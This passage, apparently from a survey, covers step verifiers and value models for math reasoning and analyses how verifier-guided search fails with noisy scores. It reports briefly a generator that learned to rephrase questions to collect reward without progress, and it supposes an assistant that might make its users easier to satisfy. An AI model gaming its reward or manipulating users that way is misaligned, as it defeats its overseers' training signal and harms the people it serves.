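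The verifier trained on rollout labels did best on GSM8K, where it scored 74.0. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 58.7% of sound ones. Those rejections are a serious fault in a step verifier, but they may be accurate value estimates on problems that the generator rarely solves. The verifier may have learned to estimate value, because that is what its labels measured.

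Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so it can penalize a verifier for detecting a flawed step. If a verifier detects the absurd line about two days in a day, it will mark that solution down even though the answer is right, and the program may return a wrong answer instead. A verifier that didn't penalize the line would keep the solution and score a point. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of right answers from the model that wrote the eight solutions, and the share with flawed steps rose with the difficulty of the problem. They also tested verifiers on the ProcessBench solutions that combine a right answer with a wrong step. The verifier trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of these. One trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels located it in 3.8%, a weakness that matters for auditing but doesn't lower its best-of-8 score.

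The reversal is fragile. The one-point difference between the first and last rows of the table is an average over seven benchmarks, and more than two thirds of it comes from Minerva Math alone. A firmer conclusion is that best-of-8 barely measures whether a verifier can find errors. Two of the team's 72-billion-parameter models, an outcome verifier and a step verifier, show this better. They chose among eight solutions almost equally well, at 68.9% and 69.3%, but scored 38.9 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

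Zhang and colleagues also found that taking the last score worked best for verifiers trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked best for the other two. Multiplying values counts the same risk several times, because each value already reflects all the earlier steps. If a solution to the baker problem passes through values of 0.78, 0.95 and 1, the product is 0.74, although the solution is certainly right.

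Four of the open verifiers they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. They take this as a sign that the verifiers had drifted from checking steps towards checking answers. A value model should also behave this way on many wrong solutions, since the value reaches 0 only when the wrong answer appears.

### Keeping the labels on which both methods agree

To address this, the team used a *consensus filter*, which kept only the solutions in which the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A verifier trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

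Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were far better in both tests on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving a correct step a soft label of 0.6 only makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. They also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before calling a step correct, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

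Their final 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, 1.4 points above majority voting. So a verifier can improve at detecting errors without becoming less accurate at selecting answers.

The filter removes cases where rollout results conflict with a competent judge's verdict. This happens when the generator cannot finish from a correct step, or when it recovers from a wrong one. Value and correctness differ in those cases, so the filter removes much of the evidence that a value model would need. This may partly explain why Cinquin and colleagues found the resulting verifier a poor guide to whether a prefix could still succeed.

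### When validity matters in itself

Faulty working may do no harm if a user needs only a number and can easily check it. It matters more in teaching, because a student may learn the mistake. Uesato and colleagues point out that a program can easily discard explanations that end in the wrong answer, but has no such test for a bad explanation that ends in the right one. They make a similar point about factual questions, where a reader can hardly rely on an answer without seeing its sources.

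A checker that looks only at the last line of a proof could pass every attempt, because every attempt can end with the statement to be proved. To define value for proofs, we first have to decide what counts as a valid proof, which means checking the steps. A proof assistant such as Lean does this for formal proofs, but an informal proof needs a human reader or a step verifier.

There is also a safety argument for judging steps. An assistant rewarded for reported satisfaction could learn to make its users easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people instead rate each action when it happens, the action earns no extra reward for its later effect on users. They did not test this, and could not have done so with school mathematics.

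### Whether the last step helped

Suppose a search holds two prefixes. The last step lowered the first prefix's value from 0.9 to 0.8 and raised the second's from 0.3 to 0.5. Ranking by value favours the first, even though only the second's last step helped. The step's advantage (A, the change in value it causes) is −0.1 for the first and +0.2 for the second.

If the program is about to sample one rollout and stop, it should still choose the first prefix, because a 0.8 chance is better than a 0.5 chance whatever happened earlier. The argument for measuring progress applies to searches that have many steps left and can keep only a few prefixes.

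*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a beam of two. One prefix has a value of 0.60, and its two best continuations have values of 0.70 and 0.55. The other prefix has a value of 0.30, and its best continuation has a value of 0.50. Ranking by value keeps the continuations at 0.70 and 0.55 and abandons the second prefix, even though the step to 0.55 lowered the value by 0.05 and the step to 0.50 raised it by 0.20.

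If the values are exact, abandoning the prefix loses little. One rollout from each survivor gives at least one success with probability 1 − 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.865. Keeping the prefix valued at 0.50 instead of the one valued at 0.55 would give 0.85. Variety is more useful when the scores are wrong, because an error about one prefix is likely to affect all its continuations. Variety also helps if a prefix that has just improved tends to keep improving under further search.

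Setlur and colleagues therefore add progress to value instead of replacing it:

score = V(generator) + α × A(prover)

The *prover* is the model whose chance of success is used to measure progress, and α sets how much progress counts. If the generator were its own prover, the prefixes at 0.8 and 0.5 would both score 0.7 at α = 1, and a larger α would favour the one at 0.5. A network that learns to predict a prover's advantages is called a *process advantage verifier*, or PAV.

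### Why another model should measure progress

In reinforcement learning, the generator's own advantages add no new information. On average, training on final answers already makes each step more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, so adding the advantages again only makes that update larger.

A weak generator may also fail from nearly every prefix, in which case the value is close to 0 before and after each step, and so is the advantage. A very strong prover succeeds from every prefix, so its advantages are uninformative too. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One step correctly eliminates y, and another wrongly concludes that 10x + 9y = 25. A strong prover reaches x = 1, y = 7 after either step, so both get an advantage of 0. A useful prover reaches the solution only after the correct step.

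The simplest way to get such a prover is to give the generator several attempts. If a perfect selector picks the best of K rollouts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ, the same formula as for the chance of a hard label of 1. The table shows how the advantages of two steps change with K.

| Generator's value before and after the step | Advantage, K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
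| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With four attempts, the credit for progress almost triples on a problem the generator rarely solves and nearly disappears where success is already likely. With 32 attempts, the credit shrinks in both rows.

A theorem in *Rewarding Progress* describes good provers more generally. For a small training update, the generator's improvement is at least proportional to the sum of two quantities. One is the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps the generator might take, which is large when the prover's success depends heavily on which step is taken. The other is the average product of the prover's and the generator's advantages, which is negative when steps that help one tend to hurt the other. The prover doesn't have to be stronger than the generator for either quantity to be large. The theorem assumes exact advantages, but a trained network only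 estimates them.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on competition problems from MATH, with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as generators and best-of-4 versions of the same models as provers. Beam search guided by the combined score was 8 to 10 points more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome verifier. That comparison mixes the benefit of search with the benefit of measuring progress. Beam search guided by the combined score also matched the accuracy of beam search guided by value alone, with about an eighth of the computation.

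The choice of prover mattered. For the 2-billion-parameter generator, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter generator, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the generator itself.

In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress as well as final answers raised accuracy by more than 7 points over rewarding final answers alone, and the smallest model reached the same accuracy with a sixth of the training. The smallest model was also the best prover for both generators in this test. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded steps according to a strong prover's value, the generator learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. A strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question, so every rephrasing earned a high reward without progress.

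### Learning the order of steps

Another way to bring in progress is to train a network on how the steps of one solution compare. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the values after each step (called Q-values in reinforcement learning) follow a fixed order within a solution. Each further correct step raises the value, because one more chance to go wrong has passed, and each further wrong step lowers it. All correct steps rank above the starting value, and all wrong steps rank far below it.

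The training loss enforces this order. For a correct step with score q, the network tries to make this fraction as large as possible:

exp(q) / [sum of exp(score) for the start and the correct steps so far + sum of exp(score + ζ) for the wrong steps]

The margin ζ makes wrong steps count as if they had scored higher, so the network has to push their scores further down. Suppose the start scores 0, two correct steps score 1 and 2, and a wrong step scores −1. For the second correct step, the fraction is 0.64 without a margin and 0.24 with ζ = 4. These scores are already in the right order, but with the margin, training still pushes the wrong step's score down strongly.

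The proof assumes that a correct prefix is always more likely to succeed than a wrong one. This assumption fails in the Game of 24, where the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct but leaves no way to reach 24, while a chain with a subtraction error may still be repaired. The method suits problems where most failures come from incorrect steps.

On the *Math-Shepherd* data, the ranking loss beat the usual yes-or-no loss. The largest gain was with 128 solutions per MATH problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where accuracy rose from 39.8% to 51.4% with the better of two margins for that case. With two other generators, the best gains were 2.6 and 2.0 points.

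### Promise and progress for agents

For agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns, a step may have no correctness label at all. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent browsing the web. The agent can click the wrong button and then go back with little harm done. To post a comment, it may first have to leave the page to log in, which is necessary even though it looks like a move away from the goal.

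They train one network to predict *promise*, their name for value, and add a second term to the loss for *progress*, the change between successive steps:

loss = (error in value)² + β × (error in the change in value)²

(The first term is also multiplied by ½.) If every prediction were exact, both terms would be zero, so the second term changes how heavily different errors are penalised but not what the network is supposed to learn. If the network overrates two successive steps by 0.1 each, the predicted change between them is still right and the second term is 0. If it overrates one by 0.1 and underrates the next by 0.1, the predicted change is wrong by 0.2 and the second term adds 0.04β. This makes the network better at comparing neighbouring steps, even if it misjudges the whole task. The search still ranks actions by a single predicted value, whereas Setlur and colleagues' search adds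 an advantage to the score.

Xi and colleagues took their labels from temporal-difference estimates, which need no extra rollouts. They tested the model in an online shop, a grid world and a crafting game based on Minecraft. With Qwen2.5-3B as the agent and their widest beam search, the results were:

| Task | Outcome model | Value only | Promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
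| BabyAI | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Each test used 100 tasks or fewer, so small differences mean little. The value-only model also learned from the final reward assigned to each step, so the table compares two kinds of label as well as two kinds of loss. In a separate experiment, removing only the progress term lowered performance in both best-of-N and beam search. On GSM8K, where correct and useful steps nearly coincide, the full method beat value alone by just 2.2 points.

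### Locating errors from final answers

Rollouts are one way to turn final answers into step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes another, in which the network learns to locate where each failed solution went wrong without being given step labels. The method assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes contains an error. The network assigns each prefix t a probability of error, pₜ, and training compares a combination of these probabilities with the solution's final mark.

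The obvious combination is the maximum, but it failed. The last prefix is the whole solution and is enough to predict the mark, so the network learned to judge only that one and gave all earlier prefixes a meaningless score. The paper uses a weighted average instead:

P(solution wrong) = Σ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

Prefixes that look wrong get more weight, but every prefix gets some. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. To predict a failure confidently, the network has to raise its score for more than the final prefix. It cannot raise the score of every prefix, because sound beginnings also occur in successful solutions, where high scores are penalized.

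This last point holds only if sound beginnings appear reasonably often in successful solutions. The paper proves that, given this condition and a small enough α, the best possible network labels every prefix correctly. The condition fails on a problem the generator never solves.

With a 7-billion-parameter base network, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the ranking loss and 27.8 for ordinary rollout labels. It also did best on average at choosing among MATH solutions from three generators, with 55.2%. The ranking loss was much better than rollout labels at finding errors but worse at choosing solutions, 52.0% to 53.8%, which is the same reversal the Qwen team found in separate experiments.

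A score of 40.2 is far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels on the same base network. This is probably partly because some right answers rest on faulty reasoning, so treating every step as sound when the final answer is right mislabels some steps. In a further test, the paper removed this noise by deriving each solution's mark from human step labels. The method then came close to a verifier trained directly on the step labels.

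### Judges that reason about each step

In *StepWiser*, a method from Meta, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine rollout labels based on progress with a judge that writes out its reasoning. They first taught the generator to divide its own solutions into coherent chunks, which cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model. They then sampled 16 rollouts after each chunk. One of their rules labels a chunk good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. At that threshold, a chunk can lower the success rate from 0.9 to 0.8 and still pass, but not from 0.9 to 0.5. A second rule is based on Setlur and colleagues' sum of value and progress.

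The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new one, looks for explicit errors, and gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the label. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 with the second rule, compared with 39.7 for a direct classifier trained on the same labels.

Both the reasoning and the labels contributed to the judge's score. With labels from the ratio rule, the judge scored 60.5 when it reasoned before giving its verdict and 47.9 when it didn't. With ordinary hard labels, the reasoning judge scored 53.8. Labels based on progress barely helped at 1.5 billion parameters, so the judge may need a certain level of skill before it can use them.

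The judge is a network trained to predict changes in success, yet it becomes surprisingly good at finding errors. A likely reason is that its instructions tell it to look for mistakes, and a mistake is often the best explanation for a sudden fall in the success rate. Looking for mistakes may also lead the judge to ignore some of the falls caused by bad luck in the sampling.

Xiong and colleagues also used the judge during generation. When it rejected a chunk, the generator deleted it and tried again, up to five times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.9% using the best direct classifier. The generator discarded about 300 tokens per solution, not counting the judge's reasoning. Labelling the training data took about 14 days on eight A100 processors.

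### Choosing what to continue, and auditing what is written

The argument for scoring by value is that a search aims to find a right answer. Setlur and colleagues argue that a generator may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. A program that penalizes those steps misses solutions it could have found. When it chooses which prefix gets the next thousand tokens, it should consider how likely this generator is to reach a right answer from each. Progress can refine that choice, but a correct step that doesn't help the generator reach a right answer should get no more tokens.

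The argument for scoring steps by correctness starts with what a reader needs to know. Zhang and colleagues hold that a step is right or wrong once it is written, whatever any model does next. An auditor often doesn't know which model wrote a solution and may have no reference answer to compare it with. Zheng and colleagues add that labels from one model's rollouts may not suit steps written by another. A low value estimate could mean that the argument is wrong or only that the problem is hard, and an auditor needs to know which.

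A program can use a value estimate to guide the search and a step verifier to check the result. How much the check adds depends on the verifier. ProcessBench contains 500 solutions to Omni-MATH problems that reach the right answer, and 259 of them have flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter verifier located the error in 56% of the flawed solutions and passed 83% of the sound ones. At most 114 flawed solutions would therefore pass, along with 200 sound ones. The share of solutions with flawed reasoning would fall from 52% to no more than 36%, which is an improvement but not enough for a student to trust the explanations.

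## How search fails when scores are imperfect

A guided search uses scores at every step, so it has many more chances to act on a wrong score than best-of-N, which uses them only once. The search's mistakes can also stop the generator from ever writing a correct solution.

Wrong scores have two costs. If the verifier overrates a hopeless prefix, the search spends part of its budget on it. With eight prefixes in the beam, one hopeless prefix wastes an eighth of the next round, and the other seven can still succeed. If hopeless prefixes fill the whole beam, the search has discarded every viable prefix. It then fails however much budget remains, because beam search never returns to a prefix it has dropped. (Some other methods can backtrack.)

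### Why the highest score is often a lucky one

Suppose a search has 64 candidate prefixes and only one is viable. Each score is the prefix's true quality plus independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit, and the viable prefix's true quality is one unit higher than that of the other 63. The viable prefix outscores any given hopeless prefix 76% of the time, which seems fairly good for a verifier.

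But the search compares the viable prefix with the highest-scoring of 63 hopeless ones. The highest of those 63 scores is typically about 2.3 units above their average, while the viable prefix's score is on average only one unit above it. A search that keeps only the top prefix therefore keeps the viable one just 11% of the time, about seven times as often as picking at random.

The table shows the chance that at least one viable prefix survives the selection.

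| Prefixes kept | 1 of 64 viable | 8 of 64 viable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 57% |
| 4 | 29% | 92% |
| 8 | 43% | 99% |
| 16 | 62% | over 99% |

A wider beam helps because noise has to raise the scores of several hopeless prefixes at once to fill it. Having more viable candidates helps even more, because noise will raise some of their scores too. Less noise also helps. If only one candidate is viable and the search keeps only one prefix, halving the noise raises the viable candidate's chance of survival from 11% to 38%, and cutting the noise to a third raises it to 73%.

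Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a formula for this effect. If one of n candidates is correct and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best wrong candidate's score exceeds its true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) on average. (This is an approximation for large n. Their more exact version gives 2.36 units for 63 wrong candidates.) They set this equal to Δ, the quality gap between correct and wrong candidates, to find the largest pool at which they expect search to help:

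n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates when the gap equals the noise, 8 when the gap is twice the noise and 91 when it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much larger pool of candidates.

The formula gives the number of candidates at which the best wrong one starts to outscore the correct one on average. Search can still be better than no search beyond that number. The example's 64 candidates far exceed it, yet choosing by score is much better than choosing at random. The formula also assumes one correct candidate in a pool of any size, although a larger pool would usually contain more.

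Dalal and colleagues tested beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. They compared plain sampling with a beam of four prefixes, each extended four ways. With the *Math-Shepherd* verifier, beam search raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. When they scored prefixes by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that generated it, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. Random noise alone can't explain the fall, because noise that affects all candidates equally can at worst make the selection random. Perplexity probably favours certain kinds of wrong step, such as fluent ones.

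### Where repeated sampling overtakes guided search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied how guided search performs as its budget grows. Yu and Wang had earlier helped develop the outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which worked very well in the Game of 24. The new study compared the *coverage* of guided search, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right, with that of *repeated sampling*, which generates complete solutions independently and discards none.

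The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH. One verifier was a value model trained on whether the generator's own solutions reached the correct final answer. The other was trained on the step labels from *Math-Shepherd*. Those labels come from rollouts, although Yu and colleagues describe the verifier as predicting whether steps are correct. The search sampled eight candidates for every prefix it kept.

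With one finished solution per problem, search guided by the step-labelled verifier beat repeated sampling on GSM8K by more than 20 points. By 16 solutions, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points lower. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at four solutions. These comparisons favor search because they give both methods the same number of finished solutions and ignore the candidates that search generated and discarded.

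The next table shows coverage with guided search minus coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 is the hardest. For the "unfamiliar" rows, Yu and colleagues removed all problems of that level from the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Step-labelled, 1 solution | Step-labelled, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
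| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Unfamiliar level 4 | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Unfamiliar level 5 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At every difficulty level, search helped when it produced one solution and hurt when it produced 32. The losses were generally larger on harder problems, where people most want search to help. Part of this trend may be a ceiling effect, because two methods that both solve nearly all the easy problems can't differ by much. The step-labelled verifier did worse than the value model in most cases, and Yu and colleagues suspect this was partly because its training data had noisy and missing labels.

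Increasing the number of candidates per round while still keeping eight did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it. The selection effect would produce this result if most of the extra candidates were hopeless.

### Failures of selection

A search can fail because the generator never produces a viable prefix or because the verifier discards the viable ones. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues examined failed value-guided searches that sampled 64 candidate prefixes per round and kept eight. They ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate viable if any rollout succeeded. They attributed a failure to generation if some round had no viable candidates, and to selection if a round had viable candidates but the search kept none. Selection accounted for 77.1% to 88.6% of failures, depending on the model and problem set.

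Those figures may be somewhat too high because a few rollouts can't reliably identify viable prefixes. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same value, 0.01. With 16 rollouts each, about ten will appear viable by luck. More than a quarter of the time, none of the eight candidates that the search keeps will appear viable, and the analysis will record a selection failure even though no verifier could have chosen better.

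A further test gives stronger evidence against the verifier. Yu and colleagues replaced the strict ranking with a lottery weighted by score, then made the odds nearly equal, so the choice was almost random. The lottery kept a viable prefix more often than the ranking did, by 11.2 percentage points on unfamiliar problems and 6.1 points on ordinary MATH problems.

When ranking prefixes by score works worse than choosing them at random, it is probably because similar prefixes get similar wrong scores. If the verifier overrates one bad idea, eight versions of that idea can fill the beam, whereas random selection would keep a mixture. Independent noise would not have this effect if the scores contained some information.

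### Coverage and the accuracy of one answer

Coverage is the right measure when a reliable checker can pick out a correct solution, as Lean can with formal proofs. A user who wants one answer to an ordinary mathematics problem needs another way to choose among the 32 solutions, and a correct solution helps only if that method selects it.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows how large this difference can be. Coverage kept rising with more samples until it was nearly perfect. But majority voting and selection with a reward model stopped improving before 100 samples, because they could not find the rare correct solutions.

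Guided search can therefore have lower coverage than repeated sampling and still give better answers. Suppose repeated sampling produces 3 right solutions out of 32 on every problem, and the 29 wrong ones usually agree on the same answer. Coverage is 100%, but a majority vote is nearly always wrong. If guided search instead produces 32 right solutions on 70% of problems and none on the rest, its coverage and its majority-vote accuracy are both 70%.

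Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only coverage, which they describe as the upper limit on the accuracy of a chosen answer. Their results show that search discards solutions that repeated sampling would have found, but not that an ordinary user would get worse answers.

### Guided search on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single chosen answer. They generated reasoning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and scored it with the 7-billion-parameter verifier that the Qwen team had trained on consensus-filtered labels. Their 23 problem sets ranged from school arithmetic to national competitions.

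| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best of 8, by last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Keep 1 prefix, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Keep 1 prefix, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Keep 4 prefixes, 6 candidates for each | 71.8% | 202 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

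No search method was significantly better than best-of-8. Beam search with four prefixes reached similar accuracy but used about two and a half times as many tokens. At least one of the eight independent solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, so a better way of choosing among them could have raised accuracy by seven points without any search.

Trying harder to maximise the verifier's score didn't help either. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 slightly lowered accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in score no longer justifies another sample. Its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4% accuracy, both significantly below best-of-8.

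Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the tree, even if it is only one step long. It finished a solution on barely half the problems, perhaps because short prefixes contain fewer steps that could lower their scores.

Monte Carlo tree search relies less on intermediate scores because it completes solutions from different points in the tree and uses the verifier's scores for the finished ones. One set of science questions lowers its average, as it scored 31.7% on them, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Over the other 22 sets, it averaged 73.0%, compared with 72.6% for best-of-8, though it generated eleven times as many tokens.

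Cinquin and colleagues then measured how closely the verifier's scores correlated with whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the verifier was trained on, than on most of the other datasets.

Even a perfect value model would show some decline, so the figures alone don't prove that the verifier was at fault. Cinquin and colleagues would have had to compare its scores with success rates from rollouts to settle that. The study covers one generator and one verifier, with a small budget of eight samples. It is good evidence that a capable step verifier can be a poor guide for search, but not that value models are also poor guides.

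### A theorem about noisy scores

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a lower limit on how often noisy scores mislead a search. They assume that

score = true value + bias + noise

The bias is a fixed error for each prefix, with a known maximum size. The noise is drawn independently for each candidate from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Neither the maximum bias nor σ grows as the solution gets longer, because later prefixes are easier to judge.

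Suppose a round has v viable and h hopeless candidates, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring one. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any hopeless one before noise. Then for any number λ,

P(search keeps a hopeless prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ᵛ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ʰ]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The proof sets a cutoff λ above the best viable candidate's score before noise. The first factor is a lower limit on the chance that every viable candidate stays below the cutoff, and the second is a lower limit on the chance that at least one hopeless candidate exceeds it. If both happen, the search picks a hopeless prefix. Since the inequality holds for every λ, we can use the λ that gives the strongest guarantee.

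For a beam of width w, the second factor becomes the probability that at least w hopeless candidates exceed the cutoff. The table applies both versions to the earlier example with one viable and 63 hopeless prefixes.

| Case | Failure guaranteed by the theorem | Exact chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise equal to the gap, keep 1 | at least 72% | 89% |
| Noise half the gap, keep 1 | at least 39% | 62% |
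| Noise equal to the gap, keep 8 | at least 42% | 57% |

Joo and Klabjan also include the generator in their analysis. If each of N sampled continuations is viable with probability p, the chance that none is viable is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. But a larger N also adds unviable candidates, each of which could score highly by chance. More sampling helps only if the first effect outweighs the second, and with a weak generator it may not.

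The risk of failure accumulates with depth because the search must keep at least one viable prefix in every round. If each round has at least a 5% risk of losing every viable prefix, at most 36% of searches can survive 20 rounds (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The same formula applies to a chain of reasoning that never repairs its errors. The total risk grows even if the risk per round does not rise, and under the theorem's assumptions the scores become more reliable with depth.

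The theorem divides prefixes into viable and hopeless ones. This suits the Game of 24, but it is of little use for a generator that can start again from almost any prefix. With such a generator, the practical danger is that the search replaces high-value prefixes with very low-value ones.

### The maximin rule

Joo and Klabjan's remedy changes how the search chooses which prefixes to keep and leaves the verifier alone. It assumes that similar prefixes have similar errors, and looks for a set of prefixes whose total score would hold up well even if those errors were as unfavourable as possible. They call this *maximin* search because it maximises the worst case. The search keeps the set of m prefixes with the highest value of

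(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities)

The second sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones, and the program calculates it from the verifier's internal representation of the text. B is the assumed size of the errors. Joo and Klabjan prove that the subtracted term is exactly the largest total error that smoothly varying score errors of size B could produce.

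Suppose the search keeps two prefixes and B is 0.2. Two nearly identical prefixes score 0.80 and 0.78. Their four similarities add up to 4, so the pair is worth 1.58 − 0.2 × √4 = 1.18. A very different prefix scores 0.70. If it is paired with the best one, the similarities add up to only 2, so the pair is worth 1.50 − 0.2 × √2 ≈ 1.22. Ordinary beam search would keep the two similar prefixes, but maximin search replaces the second with the different one to guard against scoring errors.

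This penalty addresses errors that similar prefixes share, whereas the theorem about failure concerns independent random errors. Shared errors could explain why an almost random lottery beat strict ranking in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so the penalty may be more useful than the theorem that motivates it. The true errors were unknown in the experiments, so the program set B from how much the scores varied within each solution. This is a reasonable guess, but it does not preserve the guarantee.

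Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier called Skywork o1-PRM. They used four problem sets and budgets of 16 and 64 trajectories. Both forms of guided search kept a quarter of the candidates in each round. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 settings, with four ties. The results on 500 MATH problems were:

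| Generator and budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary guided search was no better than best-of-N in three of these four rows, which agrees with the finding of Cinquin and colleagues. Maximin search beat both in every row, and with a budget of 16 the new rule added only 0.27% to the running time. Half of the 16 settings use AIME competitions with 30 problems each, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, so "best in 14 of 16" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

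In another test, on 100 MATH problems, Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. Ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4%. A varied beam therefore also helps with independent errors, even though the penalty was derived for shared ones.

### Why some guided searches win

Other studies have found clear benefits from guided search. The OVM's best search in the Game of 24 beat selection among complete solutions by 13.4 points, and Wang and colleagues' value-guided search beat majority voting by six points on competition problems. The designs differ in several ways:

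| Study | Share of candidates kept | Selections per solution | Measure | Search against independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, Game of 24 | 1 in 5 | about 3 | one chosen answer | much better |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 in 2 | 2 or 3 | weighted vote | better |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 in 8 | up to 10 or 30 | coverage | better, then worse |
| Cinquin and colleagues, beam of 4 | 1 in 6 | about 9 | one chosen answer | about equal |
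| Joo and Klabjan, ordinary search | 1 in 4 | up to 30 | one chosen answer | about equal |

The winning searches made few selections. Value-guided search also discards only half of its candidates each time. In the example with one viable prefix among 64, keeping half preserves that prefix 84% of the time, while keeping eight preserves it 43% of the time. But such mild selection gives a good verifier less influence. Wang and colleagues also finish with a weighted vote, so a single overrated solution can't decide the answer.

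*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* describes Gambit, a similarly cautious system for long reasoning traces. Gambit doesn't copy a trace until it reaches a minimum length. At intervals, it replaces only the few lowest-ranked traces with new branches from the highest-ranked ones. It ranks traces by their average step score, which reduces the effect of a single lucky score, and it also ends with a weighted vote. Compared with methods that discard weak traces without replacing them, its accuracy was up to 6.7 percentage points higher on one competition and up to 3.3 higher on another. Each competition has 30 problems, so these gains amount to two problems and one problem. A larger benefit was that Gambit used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than ordinary parallel sampling.

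One of the paper's examples shows how much a search can gain when the score is right. On a hard AIME problem, 6.2% of independent solutions succeeded. When the program paused 64 solutions midway and sampled 64 continuations from the highest-ranked one, 87.5% succeeded. Because all 64 continuations started from the same partial solution, they would all have failed if it had been hopeless.

Differences between verifiers also matter, but they don't fully explain why the studies' results differ. Yu and colleagues' value models were trained on the generator's own solutions, as the earlier OVM was, so matching the verifier to the generator wasn't enough to prevent the losses at large budgets. The Game of 24 may be easier to score, because whether a position can still reach 24 depends only on the few numbers left, and many solutions pass through the same position.

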